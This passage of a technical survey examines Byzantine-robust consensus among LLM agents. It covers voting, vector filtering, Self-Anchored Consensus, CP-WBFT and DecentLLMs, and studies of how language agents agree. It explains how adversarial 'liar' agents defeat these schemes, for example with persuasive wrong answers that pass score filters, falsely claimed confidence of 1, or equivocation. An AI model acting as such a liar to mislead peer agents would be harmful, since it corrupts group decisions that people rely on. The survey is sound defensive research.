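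To compare written answers, the agents can reduce each answer to a label and count votes, turn it into a point in space and filter the points, or score its quality and discard the answers that score low.

### Votes over labels

Voting works if the designer can list the possible answers in advance. The agents relay their votes until they all hold the same set of votes, then count them.

If the result must be something an honest agent proposed, the number of agents needed depends on the number of options. An option is safe only if it has at least F+1 votes, since F votes could all come from liars. With m options, mF agents may split into m groups of F, which leaves no option safe. With one more agent, some option must get at least F+1 votes. A complete graph therefore needs at least the larger of mF+1 and the usual 3F+1 agents. With five possible causes and F = 2, that means eleven agents instead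 of seven.

The group can also require the lead of more than F votes described earlier, but then it decides less often. Xu and Ounis tested this with ten agents and F = 2 on 50 claims, which the agents could judge supported, refuted or lacking evidence. Requiring a lead of three votes cut the share of claims decided from 90% to 72%, and from 92% to 64% when the liars could read the honest answers before voting.

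A vote for one option leaves out what an agent thinks of the others. Agents can rank the options instead, but the majority preferences can then form a cycle. Suppose one agent's order is certificate, disk, update, another's is disk, update, certificate, and a third's is update, certificate, disk. Two of the three put the certificate above the disk, two put the disk above the update, and two put the update above the certificate, so voting on each pair separately would not produce a ranking.

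*Byzantine Preferential Voting* (Melnyk, Wang and Wattenhofer, 2018) solves this for complete graphs in which fewer than a third of the agents are faulty. Its procedure takes F+1 rounds, each with a different leader. The agents exchange rankings, and an agent proposes a pair, such as certificate above disk, if it finds that order in at least n−F of them. An agent that receives F+1 proposals for a pair treats it as fixed. The leader then sends out its own ranking, and the others adopt it unless it contradicts a pair they have fixed.

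Melnyk and colleagues prove that the fixed pairs never form a cycle. If all the honest agents rank the certificate above the disk, it is also above the disk in the final ranking. Liars have more influence where honest agents disagree, because a faulty leader in an early round can get its own order adopted and a later honest leader may pass it on.

These methods count conclusions and ignore the reasons given for them, so a liar can vote with the honest majority and attach a false explanation. That explanation does harm if another agent acts on it.

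### Answers as points in space

An embedding model turns a text into a list of d numbers, called a vector, and places texts with similar meanings close together. Agents could filter these vectors. The range rule then requires the agreed vector to be a weighted average of the honest agents' vectors. In two dimensions, it must lie inside a rubber band stretched around the honest agents' vectors.

Running the ordinary filter on each number separately can break this rule. *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) gives an example with three honest agents and one liar. Here, the honest agents' numbers are the probabilities they assign to the three causes of the payment failure, and the liar, S, sends zeros.

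| | Certificate | Disk | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| C | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average without each column's highest and lowest | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each result lies within the honest range for its column, but the three add up to 1/2, so they aren't probabilities, whereas every weighted average of the honest vectors adds up to 1. Rescaling would fix the total, but only because the designer knows what it should be.

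Treating each vector as a whole preserves the rule but requires more agents as d grows. Suppose four agents hold the corners of a triangular pyramid, and any one of them may be lying. Because A might be lying, the answer must be on the face that joins the other three corners, and the same goes for B, C and D. The four faces have no point in common, so four agents are too few, although they are enough for single numbers. Vaidya and Garg proved that exact agreement in a complete graph requires at least (d+1)F+1 or 3F+1 agents, whichever is larger.

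Agents that only filter what their neighbours send need still more company. Vaidya (2013), in *Iterative Byzantine Vector Consensus in Incomplete Graphs*, proved that on any graph

$$n \geq (d+2)F+1.$$

With d = 2 and F = 1, for example, four agents are too few. Three honest agents start at the corners of a triangle, and the liar tells each one that it is at that agent's corner. Each honest agent has to allow for either of the agents at the other two corners being the liar. The only point that is safe in both cases is its own corner, so no honest agent moves.

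| Numbers per answer (d) | Exact agreement, F = 1 | Filtering, F = 1 | Exact agreement, F = 2 | Filtering, F = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 13 | 15 |
| 768 | 770 | 771 | 1,539 | 1,541 |

In Vaidya's filter, an agent looks at every set of (d+1)F+1 vectors it received. Tverberg's theorem guarantees that each set can be divided into F+1 groups that all surround a common point. At most F agents lie, so at least one group contains only vectors from honest agents, and the common point satisfies the range rule. The agent averages all these points with its own vector.

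Vaidya proved that this works on graphs that meet a certain condition, which requires every agent to have at least (d+1)F+1 incoming links. He also found a condition that every suitable graph must meet, but the two conditions differ when d is above 1, so his results don't settle the exact requirement.

Vector methods suit answers made up of a few numbers, such as a cost, a duration and a risk. A text embedding commonly has 768 numbers or more, so these methods would need hundreds of agents to handle one, and the point the agents agreed on might not correspond to any sentence.

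A method that needs less computation is to discard any text whose embedding lies far from the rest. This fails when honest agents word their reasons freely. In ten tasks, Xu and Ounis found that honest texts lay at a median angle of 30 degrees from their centre, and a tenth lay more than 57 degrees away. Texts from liars who backed the majority verdict with corrupted reasoning had median angles of 33 to 49 degrees. A cut-off strict enough to exclude most of these liars would also exclude many honest agents.

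In a larger test, Xu and Ounis allowed each check to reject 5% of honest answers. The embedding check caught at most 8% of the attacks, while a simple comparison of wording caught 38% to 80%, depending on the type of attack. In a small trial with eight tasks, a stricter answer format cut the spread of honest answers by a factor of twenty and left the attacks as far from them as before, so distance could separate the two.

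### Scores that each agent gives its neighbours

Lee and colleagues have each agent judge the answers it receives on their merits. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent does the following:

1. It answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores theirs. The scoring prompt tells the model to solve the problem itself before judging an answer.
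3. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It gives its model the remaining answers with their scores and asks for a revised answer. The prompt recommends answers with higher scores but lets the model keep its own.
5. It scores the revised answer and returns to step 2.

The tests ran for six rounds. Scoring all the neighbours takes one model call per round and revising takes another, so seven agents make 91 calls for each question.

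An agent filters more when it rates its own answer higher. An agent that rates its answer 0.1 discards almost nothing, while an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and stay wrong. Lee and colleagues identify overconfidence as a key way the method can fail.

Step 4 also differs from the original filter, in which a W-MSR agent averages the values it kept, so the result stays within their range. A language model revising an answer can write something no agent proposed, so the range rule no longer holds.

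### Results with seven and nine agents

Most tests used seven agents: four on a strong model, two on a weak one, and one liar. The weak agents counted as faulty along with the liar, so F was 3. Lee and colleagues compared their method with CP-WBFT, in which agents trust the confidence that others report. Zheng, Chen and colleagues designed CP-WBFT for groups that mix stronger and weaker models, as described in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025).

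The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with ranges where the results differed between graphs. SAC stands for Self-Anchored Consensus. The last two columns give the share of questions on which the majority of honest agents ended up right.

| Test and strong model | Strong agents, before and after SAC | Weak agents, before and after SAC | Honest majority, SAC | Honest majority, CP-WBFT |
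|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MATH problems, GPT-4o-mini | 77–81 → 77–80 | 22–26 → 26–38 | 78–79 | 38–49 |
| 30 commonsense questions, GPT-5 | 83–84 → 78–82 | 73–77 → 75–80 | 77–83 | 17–27 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68 → 71–72 | 42–44 → 55–60 | 73–75 | 47–50 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74–78 → 67–70 | 63–72 → 72–78 | 77–83 | 0 |
| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6-sol | 100 → 93 | none | 93 | 10 |

Self-Anchored Consensus did far better than CP-WBFT in every test. It mostly helped weak agents. Strong agents gained a few points on MATH-500 but lost up to ten points on AIME, a mathematics competition.

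The test with the strongest model used HMMT-25, another mathematics competition, with three liars and no weak agents. All four GPT-5.6-sol agents solved every problem before they communicated. After six rounds they were right 93% of the time with Self-Anchored Consensus and 10% with CP-WBFT. On the complete graph, a single vote would have kept them at 100%, because each would have counted four correct answers, including its own, against at most three wrong ones. The result shows that the scoring limits the damage liars can do, but here the agents would have done better without revising their answers.

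With nine agents (six strong, two weak and one liar), the honest majority was right on 87–90% of 30 MATH problems, compared with 23–43% for CP-WBFT. Lee and colleagues also tested groups of seven agents with one, two and three liars, each added liar replacing a weak agent. The honest majority was right on 83–97% of problems, with no steady decline as liars were added. With only 30 problems, each problem changes these figures by more than three points.

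Extra rounds don't reliably improve the answers. On the commonsense questions, the strong agents' accuracy fell from about 83% to 62–68% after one round, recovered to 78–80% after two, and was 68–72% after five. Stopping after one round instead of two would have given a considerably worse result. Under the W-MSR filter, by contrast, the gap between honest values can never grow.

The honest agents also didn't reach agreement. In one MATH test, the strong agents ended with 80% of their answers correct and the weak ones with 26%, so on average a strong and a weak agent must have given different answers to more than half of the problems.

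### A graph that passes while honest agents hear only liars

Lee and colleagues require a graph that is (F+1)-robust, whereas the simple test for equivocators under the W-MSR filter requires (2F+1)-robustness. They argue that the lower level is enough because every answer that survives the filter scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent, and because some agent can still reach all the others after each agent drops up to F incoming links.

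Both statements can be true while the filter removes every honest message. Suppose seven agents are all linked to one another and F = 3. This graph is 4-robust, as the condition requires. A, B, C and D are honest, and X, Y and Z are liars who write persuasive wrong answers. A gives the following scores:

| Answer from | A's score | A's decision |
|---|---|---|
| A itself | 0.80 | Keeps |
| B | 0.70 | Discards |
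| C | 0.65 | Discards |
| D | 0.60 | Discards |
| X | 0.90 | Keeps |
| Y | 0.90 | Keeps |
| Z | 0.85 | Keeps |

All the answers A keeps score at least 0.60, so the first statement holds. If B, C and D filter in the same way, no message from one honest agent to another survives. The second statement still holds, because X can reach everyone. Lee and colleagues conclude from the second statement that the reliable agents stay connected to each other after filtering, but here no links between them remain.

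An agent needs at least 2F+1 neighbours to be sure of keeping one honest answer, since F neighbours may be liars and the agent may discard F others. For F = 3 it needs seven neighbours, but the agents in this graph have six. Filtering numbers despite three equivocators takes at least 3F+1 = 10 agents, so the seven-agent and nine-agent networks are too small for the classical guarantee.

The W-MSR filter discards extremes on both sides, but Self-Anchored Consensus discards only low scores, because a high score is supposed to indicate a good answer. A persuasive lie therefore passes the filter, and the revision prompt recommends it over any honest answer with a lower score. If every honest agent scores the lie highest and follows the recommendation, a single liar can persuade all of them in a complete graph of any size.

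With a perfect scorer, however, (F+1)-robustness is enough, because the honest agents stay connected to each other even if all the liars fall silent. An agent with the right answer keeps it, and an agent with a wrong answer adopts the right one as soon as it receives it. The 3F+1 limit doesn't apply here, because it assumes that agents can't recognise the right answer. The method therefore suits questions whose answers an agent can check, for instance by running a program. It offers little protection on questions where a good argument for a wrong answer is hard to detect.

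The experiments did not test the graph condition because they included no graphs below the threshold. According to the paper's appendix, every graph was at least 4-robust. Results were similar across graphs, which fits the theory but would also be expected if the graph had no effect.

The liars were also easy to spot. They replayed answers that a weak model had given to unrelated questions, which a scorer that solves the problem first can easily reject. Each liar also sent all its neighbours the same answer, so the tests included no equivocation.

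### Confidence reported by the sender

CP-WBFT relies on the sender's confidence instead of the receiver's judgement. Each agent attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to its answer, and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

A liar can exploit both steps by claiming a confidence of 1. In a complete graph, every agent that is less than certain adopts the liar's answer at once. Even if nobody adopted it, one supporter at 1.0 would beat six at 0.95. The liars in Lee and colleagues' experiments claimed a confidence of 1, which explains how the accuracy of four agents with perfect answers could fall to 10%.

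Zheng and colleagues did not test such liars. Their "Byzantine" agents were weaker models that followed the procedure and reported their confidence as asked. In their hardest tests, six of the seven agents were weak, and the seventh ran a somewhat better model. For each task, they used ten questions selected because strong models did well on them and weak models did badly.

They also tried replacing an agent's written confidence with an estimate from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal values and estimates whether the answer is right. On held-out examples, the probes were correct 84–85% of the time for mathematics and 93–95% for questions about safe behaviour. With these probes, the group chose the right answer to all ten questions in both tasks, on every graph shape tested.

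This doesn't contradict the one-third limit on faulty agents, because nobody falsified a reading. The probe requires access to each agent's model. If agents belong to different owners, a dishonest owner can report any reading. A single trusted operator that reads all the models can act as the trusted counter.

### Pooling the scores of several evaluators

In DecentLLMs, the system that Jo and Park present in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, worker agents answer the question independently and a separate group of evaluator agents judges the answers. Each evaluator rates every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency, and sends its ratings to the other evaluators. For each answer, the evaluators calculate the geometric median of the ratings, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The answer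 with the highest combined score wins.

The geometric median limits the effect of extreme ratings. In one worked example, eight honest evaluators gave an answer between 66 and 100 out of 100, and a dishonest one gave it 0. The geometric median produced a combined score of 88, where a plain average would have produced 79, and the answer, which was correct, won.

The honest evaluators were less consistent on other answers to the same question. One correct answer got 19 points from o4-mini and 100 from Qwen3-32B. A wrong answer scored 83 overall, ahead of two correct ones. Jo and Park warn that dishonest evaluators gain influence when honest scores vary this much.

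They added dishonest evaluators to the eight honest ones. The system still chose a correct answer with six dishonest evaluators, but with seven it chose a dishonest worker's answer, even though most evaluators were still honest. This is consistent with their stated limit of six dishonest evaluators out of fifteen.

Taking the ordinary median of the total scores, a simpler rule, might have been enough. If the honest evaluators had kept their scores from the worked example, this median would have given the dishonest worker 39 points and the two best answers, both correct, 66 each. With an honest majority, the ordinary median always satisfies the range rule, but the geometric median of vectors is not guaranteed to. Ensuring that five ratings jointly satisfy the range rule with F dishonest evaluators would take 6F+1 evaluators in total, so a group of nine could tolerate only one dishonest member.

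On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, DecentLLMs answered 71 correctly. Jo and Park estimated that systems in which a leader proposes the answer would get 64 right if two thirds of the agents must approve it, and 50 if a simple majority is enough. They did not run those systems, but based the estimates on an assumption about how good the leader's answer would have to be for enough agents to accept it.

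DecentLLMs makes strong assumptions about communication. Every worker must be able to reach every evaluator, and the evaluators must be able to reach each other. Messages are signed and arrive within a known time, and a broadcast procedure ensures that all evaluators receive the same answers and ratings even if a sender equivocates. These assumptions let the system aim to work with only an honest majority, whereas more than two thirds would have to be honest if agents could equivocate over private links.

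| Method | Who judges an answer | Communication it relies on | What has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Anchored Consensus | Each agent that receives it | An (F+1)-robust graph, according to Lee and colleagues | Each honest agent's own scoring |
| CP-WBFT | The agent that sends it | Links to neighbours, then a count across the whole group | The reported confidence |
| DecentLLMs | A separate group of evaluators | Signed, timely messages that reach all evaluators alike | Most evaluators, with fairly consistent scores |

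CP-WBFT and DecentLLMs are designed to end with one answer for the group, while Self-Anchored Consensus leaves each agent with its own. If users of Self-Anchored Consensus need a joint decision, the agents can reduce their final answers to labels and choose one by relaying votes. Seven fully linked agents could then withstand two equivocators, fewer than the three Lee and colleagues set their filter to handle.

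## Testing whether language agents reach agreement as the theorems predict

The filter theorems describe agents that compute their next value with a fixed formula. When a language model picks the next value instead, the honest agents may disagree even if the graph meets every condition. Three studies from 2026 tested this. In two of them, agents tried to agree on a number, and the third measured how models change their beliefs after hearing from a peer.

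### Agreeing on a number with nothing at stake

Berdoz and colleagues put four, eight or sixteen agents in a complete graph. The agents ran either Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B. In each round, every agent read the others' latest numbers and reasons, proposed a number, and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, and failed if they hadn't done so within 50 rounds.

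Without liars, this task is easy for an ordinary program. If every agent adopts the lowest number it has seen, the group agrees after one exchange. The language agents reached valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of their runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%.

Few of the runs failed because they broke the strict validity rule, which requires the final number to be one that an honest agent started with. Most of the failed runs ran out of time.

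The wording of the prompt made a difference too. Qwen3-14B groups with no liars agreed in 75.4% of runs when the prompt didn't mention liars, but in 59.1% when it said there might be some. With the warning, they also took about twice as long.

Earlier work suggests why larger groups do worse. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, had agents choose between two options, with nothing to favour either. One agent at a time saw everyone's current choice and chose again. For all but one of the models, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed the curve

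$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right].$$

Here m is the average opinion, which runs from −1 when everyone favours the second option to 1 when everyone favours the first, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. A group of N agents settles quickly only if β is above roughly (ln N)/2. Larger groups therefore need a higher β, but for most models β fell as the group grew. The largest group that could be expected to agree had about 30 agents with Llama 3 70B and about 1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo, both of which are now long out of date.

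Agreement also depends heavily on the model when agents have something at stake. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) describes a game in which 36 agents chose between red and blue. Half would earn more if everyone chose red and half if everyone chose blue, but nobody earned anything unless all 36 matched within 50 rounds. Six open models, mostly from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and ChatGPT 5.6-sol played under the same six sets of conditions. The open models together agreed in 2 of 1,080 games, and ChatGPT agreed in 129 of 180. The low success rates of small models are therefore a poor guide to what a current leading model can do.

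### Adding liars to the group

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four liars to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one liar sharply reduced the rate of agreement. The honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number, and most failed runs again timed out.

These liars broadcast their messages, so the 2F+1 limit applies when rounds are timed. With a suitable procedure, the largest group, which had twelve agents, could withstand five liars. But no procedure could guarantee the stricter form of validity. If eight honest agents and a liar all start with different numbers, the honest agents can't tell which number is the liar's, and the group may pick it.

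The rules of the game may have caused some of the stalls. Stopping required a two-thirds majority, so with four liars among twelve agents, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop if the liars voted to continue. The prompt that warned of liars was also inconsistent. According to one line, honest agents won only if *all* agents proposed the same number, which a liar can always prevent. According to a later line, only the honest agents had to match. An agent that took the first line literally would have had no reason to vote to stop.

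### Trimming the numbers before the model reads them

Anand and Pappas tested a filter on 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B in a complete graph. The agents again had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50, but each agent saw only the previous round's numbers, and each run lasted a fixed number of rounds. A run succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number at the end, even if that number was outside the range of their starting numbers, so the results measure agreement but not validity.

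With 15 honest agents, the 3F+1 limit allows up to seven liars. But without a filter, the agents failed in every run with six liars, whether the run lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

The filter is a short piece of code that sorts the numbers an agent receives, removes the f lowest and the f highest, and passes the rest to the model, which chooses the agent's next number. In the W-MSR filter, the code also calculates the next number.

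The table shows how often the honest agents agreed at three temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

| Temperature | No liars, no filter | Two liars, no filter | Two liars, filter | Four liars, no filter | Four liars, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

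Each figure comes from only ten runs, and a method that works 75% of the time would succeed in all ten in about one experiment in eighteen. Without the filter, runs with two liars succeeded 40%, 70% and 20% of the time over 10, 20 and 30 rounds, with no clear trend. The evidence for the filter is stronger in the main experiment, which had 30 runs for each number of liars and reached agreement in about 100% of them.

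The filter also worked when it was set for more liars than were present. With f fixed at 6, the agents agreed in all ten runs at each setting of zero, two and four liars, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% of runs without the filter. Anand and Pappas attribute this to the honest numbers left after trimming being close together. With no liars, removing twelve numbers leaves an agent in a group of fifteen with two or three, all from the middle of the list. The model then has little to choose between, which would explain why trimming helps even when no agent is lying.

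The liars were easy to filter out because their prompts told some to propose numbers near the top of the scale and others near the bottom, and trimming removes extreme numbers. This is probably why the filter kept working with more than seven liars, when the theory no longer guarantees that it will. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a liar could evade the filter by staying within the honest range.

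Every message was also a broadcast, so all the honest agents had nearly the same list. Code that took the median of the whole list would have given them all the same number after one round, without using the model. The experiment included no equivocators, which could have sent each agent a different number.

The near-perfect result doesn't hold for every group. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that three honest Qwen3.5-9B agents agreed in only 46% of runs on their own. The W-MSR filter raised agreement from 24% to 37% against a liar sending extreme values, and from 14% to 23% against a trained liar.

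Anand and Pappas also tested a graph with some links missing. They checked every possible division of the agents and confirmed that the graph met the partition condition of Vaidya and colleagues for up to four liars but not for five. With up to four liars, the honest agents usually reached agreement with each other, and they did worse with more liars, as the theory suggests. But they did nearly as well without the filter as with it.

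They attribute this to the graph having so many links that the honest majority was already robust. That doesn't explain why unfiltered agents did badly on a complete graph, since no graph is more robust. Perhaps a small model performs better when it is given fewer numbers, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Whether models stay within the range of what they hear

An agent that averages its own value with those of other agents always ends up between the lowest and highest of those values. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested whether language models do the same. The test used eight models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and 45 claims, of which 15 were true, 15 were common myths and 15 were unsettled.

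Each exchange began with a conversation in which the model had already given its confidence in a claim, such as 35%. The model then received a peer's figure, such as 65%, and gave a new one. Dhayalkar combined each of the 45 claims with seven starting figures, seven peer figures and four wordings of the peer's message. The total was 73,080 exchanges, including some in which the model gave a new figure without receiving a peer's message. The study averaged the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, rather than using a single written answer.

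The weight that a model gave to its peer follows from the change in its answer:

$$\lambda = \frac{x_i' - x_i}{x_j - x_i}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's earlier figure, $x_j$ is the peer's and $x_i'$ is the model's new one. A model that moves halfway towards its peer has a weight of 0.5. A weight above 1 means the model moves past the peer's figure, and a negative weight means it moves away. Averaging allows only weights between 0 and 1.

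| Model | Left the range | Left the range against its own drift | Moved away from the peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68.3% | 38.0% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.9% | 10.2% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.3% | 8.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.1% | 12.7% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.0% | 4.9% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.4% | 3.7% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.2% | 8.5% | 4.7% |

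Models change their answers even when asked to reconsider alone, and much of the movement in the "left the range" column was in the direction of this drift. The next column counts only movement out of the range in the opposite direction. The peer also repeated the model's own figure in one of every seven exchanges. The range was then a single point, so almost any change counted as leaving it. These exchanges could account for up to 14 percentage points of each figure in the "left the range" column. The last column excludes them because it covers only exchanges in which the two figures were at least 30 points apart.

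Larger models also leave the range of the agents' starting values. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three agents diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms. Each agent read one other agent's answer per round, for five rounds. In 77% of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, some agent's confidence in the correct disease rose more than 10 points above the highest level any agent had started with. The same happened in 23% of runs with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b.

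Pokharel and Dantu suggest that each agent has a hidden anchor, a belief of its own that keeps influencing its answer whatever its neighbours say. A formula with such anchors predicted new runs much better than averaging did for Llama, but not for the other two models. Pokharel and Dantu infer the anchor from the agents' answers and don't identify it inside the model. The study also had no agents that reconsidered their answers alone, so it can't show how much of the rise depended on the discussion.

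Models may stay within the range more often when their training doesn't favour any particular answer. Training gives a model no reason to prefer 17 to 32 in the number game, but it may have taught the model a lot about whether goldfish have a three-second memory. The number game may therefore be an easier test of the range assumption than a factual question.

### Which step of the convergence proof breaks

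The proof for the W-MSR filter starts from the fact that the highest honest value can never rise and the lowest can never fall. If a model can land outside the range of what it hears by up to δ, the gap D between the highest and lowest honest values satisfies only

$$D(t+1) \leq D(t) + 2\delta.$$

Suppose A is at 0.6 and B at 0.7, and each reads the other's value. If A moves to 0.8 and B to 0.5, each lands 0.1 outside the starting range, which violates validity, and the gap between them grows from 0.1 to 0.3. The two values need not approach any limit, so the rest of the proof no longer applies.

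Negative weights also undermine a later step, in which a lower value that survives the filter pulls down an honest agent near the top. An agent that moves away from the values it receives goes up instead. No choice of links can correct this, because the problem is how the agent responds to messages.

Language agents may still reach agreement, though the proof does not guarantee that they will. Dhayalkar ran 640 groups of twelve language agents for eight rounds each. Depending on the model, the gap between the highest and lowest beliefs grew in 5.9% to 25.6% of rounds. It never grew when a program repeated the same exchanges using averages.

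Drift can also carry a whole group out of its starting range. If every round adds an average of b to the group's belief, then after T rounds the average belief is

$$m(T) = \min\{1,\; m(0) + Tb\}.$$

If belief drifts upward by a constant b = 0.02 per round, a group that starts at 0.3 reaches certainty after 35 rounds. Real drift isn't so constant, but some groups did end up believing false claims. Average belief in two such claims finished at 0.73 in groups running Qwen2.5-7B, 0.79 in those running Gemma-3-4B, and 0.14 in those running Llama-3.1-8B.

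### Whether the graph matters

In these twelve-agent groups, how the agents were linked made little difference to their final beliefs. Dhayalkar compared a complete graph, a ring, a star and a small-world graph, in which most links are local and a few are long shortcuts. The final belief in false claims moved by at most 0.11 when only the graph changed, and by up to 0.82 when the model changed.

A simulation of 10,000 agents gave a similar result. Running that many models would have cost too much, so the simulation used a formula fitted to the measured exchanges. In predicting the real agents' next answers, averaging made errors 1.28 to 4.05 times as large as the formula's. The simulation used 27 graphs with different algebraic connectivity, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian matrix described earlier. Algebraic connectivity alone explained none of the variation in the average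 final belief.

This is good evidence that the model matters more than the graph for what a group ends up believing. It is weaker evidence against the classical theory, in which algebraic connectivity predicts how fast agents converge, not which belief they converge on. If 10,000 agents with random starting beliefs did average their beliefs, their final average would also be nearly the same on every graph. Some of the simulated graphs had an algebraic connectivity of 0, so they were in separate pieces. Agents in different pieces could not have reached agreement by exchanging messages, but the average belief wouldn't show this.

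Algebraic connectivity is also a poor substitute for robustness. The network of two groups of four agents, on which the filter stalls, has an algebraic connectivity of 2 but is only 1-robust. The network grown from five agents by linking each new agent to the three before it stays 3-robust as it grows, while its algebraic connectivity falls towards zero.

The experiments could not have tested robustness. Each agent read only one neighbour per round, so it could not compare several messages and discard the extreme ones, and no agent equivocated. Some simulations included stubborn agents, the closest equivalent to liars, whose beliefs were fixed at 0.95. Making a tenth of the agents stubborn moved the average belief by at most 0.15, but it cut the share of runs that reached agreement from 100% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

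That drop may partly reflect how Dhayalkar defined agreement, as a standard deviation of beliefs below 0.12. If the calculation includes the stubborn agents, a tenth of the group at 0.95 keeps the standard deviation above 0.12 whenever the others settle below 0.55, even if they agree perfectly with each other. The classical theorems require only the honest agents to agree.

Studies that looked at agreement itself did find effects of the graph. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. Another model scored each message from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The agents usually reached a consensus, but averaging was no better than chance at predicting whether it would be for, against or neutral. Groups tended to turn against Bitcoin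 and in favour of veganism, even when most of the agents had started on the other side.

The speed of convergence did match the theory. Averaging predicts that disagreement halves after about

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\lambda_2|}$$

rounds, where $\lambda_2$ is now the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of weights that agents give one another. It is generally closer to 1 in graphs with fewer links. An eigenvalue of 0.8 gives a halving time of about three rounds, and 0.9 gives nearly seven. The times that Yazici and colleagues measured lay close to this curve.

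In the colour game, whether the agents agreed at all depended partly on the graph. The table gives the number of games out of 30 in which ChatGPT 5.6-sol agents agreed.

| Graph | With messages to neighbours | Seeing only neighbours' colours |
|---|---|---|
| A few agents with many links | 30 | 28 |
| Small-world | 30 | 23 |
| Nine tight groups of four, joined in a ring | 18 | 0 |

In the usual construction of the graph with tight groups, each agent has at most one neighbour outside its group of four, so the graph is only 1-robust, like the graph on which the filter stalls. An agent that follows the majority of its neighbours has little reason to change colour once its group has settled on one, so some groups can stay red and others blue indefinitely.

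Messages helped because agents passed on news from further away. Jones and colleagues quote an agent telling a neighbour about a larger blue cluster beyond the agents it could see. This informal relaying overcame the missing links in more than half of the games, though no game included a liar who could pass on false news.

### A filter in code or an instruction in the prompt

The simplest way to try to make a model follow an update rule is to describe the rule in its prompt. Yazici and colleagues told agents how much weight to give their own opinions and their neighbours'. Stating the weights as numbers halved the final disagreement, from 0.165 to 0.083 on the 0–1 scale. But the agents still weren't following the rule, because the final opinion was not the weighted average implied by those numbers.

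Anand and Pappas's prompt also told honest agents to move towards the bulk of the other proposals. All the agents in the complete graph had this instruction, but only those with the filter agreed reliably. Small models evidently do not trim a list of numbers dependably when told in general terms to favour the middle, whereas a few lines of code do it every time.

Trimming in code isn't enough for the theorem to apply, however, if the model then chooses the next value. Suppose an agent at 10 keeps 12 and 16 after filtering. The model might still answer 30, which breaks the range rule, or stay at 10 in every round, which can prevent agreement.

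Code can instead do the averaging as well, so that the model supplies only the starting value. The program is then the honest agent in the theorem. If the network is robust enough, the guarantees hold against equivocators whichever model is used, however it drifts, and however its peers word their messages. This answers Dhayalkar's objection for any task whose answer is a number, provided that each agent's owner runs the code as agreed.

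The drawback is that the agents do no further reasoning after their first answers, and their reasons never enter the average. Averaging can also be the wrong way to combine evidence. Suppose two agents each start undecided about a claim, and separate pieces of evidence bring both of them to 70%. Each agent's odds are then 7 to 3, and combining the evidence multiplies them to 49 to 9, or about 84%. This correct answer lies outside the range of the agents' own answers, so averaging can't reach it. Some of the updates that break the proof may therefore be good reasoning, but not all of them are. Llama-3.1-70B left the range most often in the diagnosis experiment, but its groups were right in only 43% of runs, compared with 57% for the other two models.

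A compromise is to let the model influence the next value within limits set by the code:

$$x_i[t+1] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar{x}_i[t] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,c_i[t].$$

Here $\bar{x}_i[t]$ is the filter's average, and $c_i[t]$ is the model's choice, which the code moves to the nearest end of the range of kept values if it falls outside that range. In the example, the filter's average of 10, 12 and 16 is 12.7. The model outputs 30, the code changes it to 16, and the agent moves to 14.3.

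The W-MSR theorem still applies. Any number between the lowest and highest kept values is a weighted average of those two, so the new value is a weighted average of the kept values, each with at least half the weight the filter gave it. The theorem allows the weights to change from round to round as long as they stay above a fixed minimum. The agents may take longer to converge, but they still can't reach 84% from two starting values of 70%. None of these studies tested such a blend.

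Agents can also discuss their evidence before the filter starts. Each agent then gives a number that reflects what it has learned, and the code runs the filter on those numbers. This allows the two agents at 70% to reach 84% together. But the range rule protects only the numbers that agents hold when the discussion ends, and a persuasive liar may already have changed them by then.

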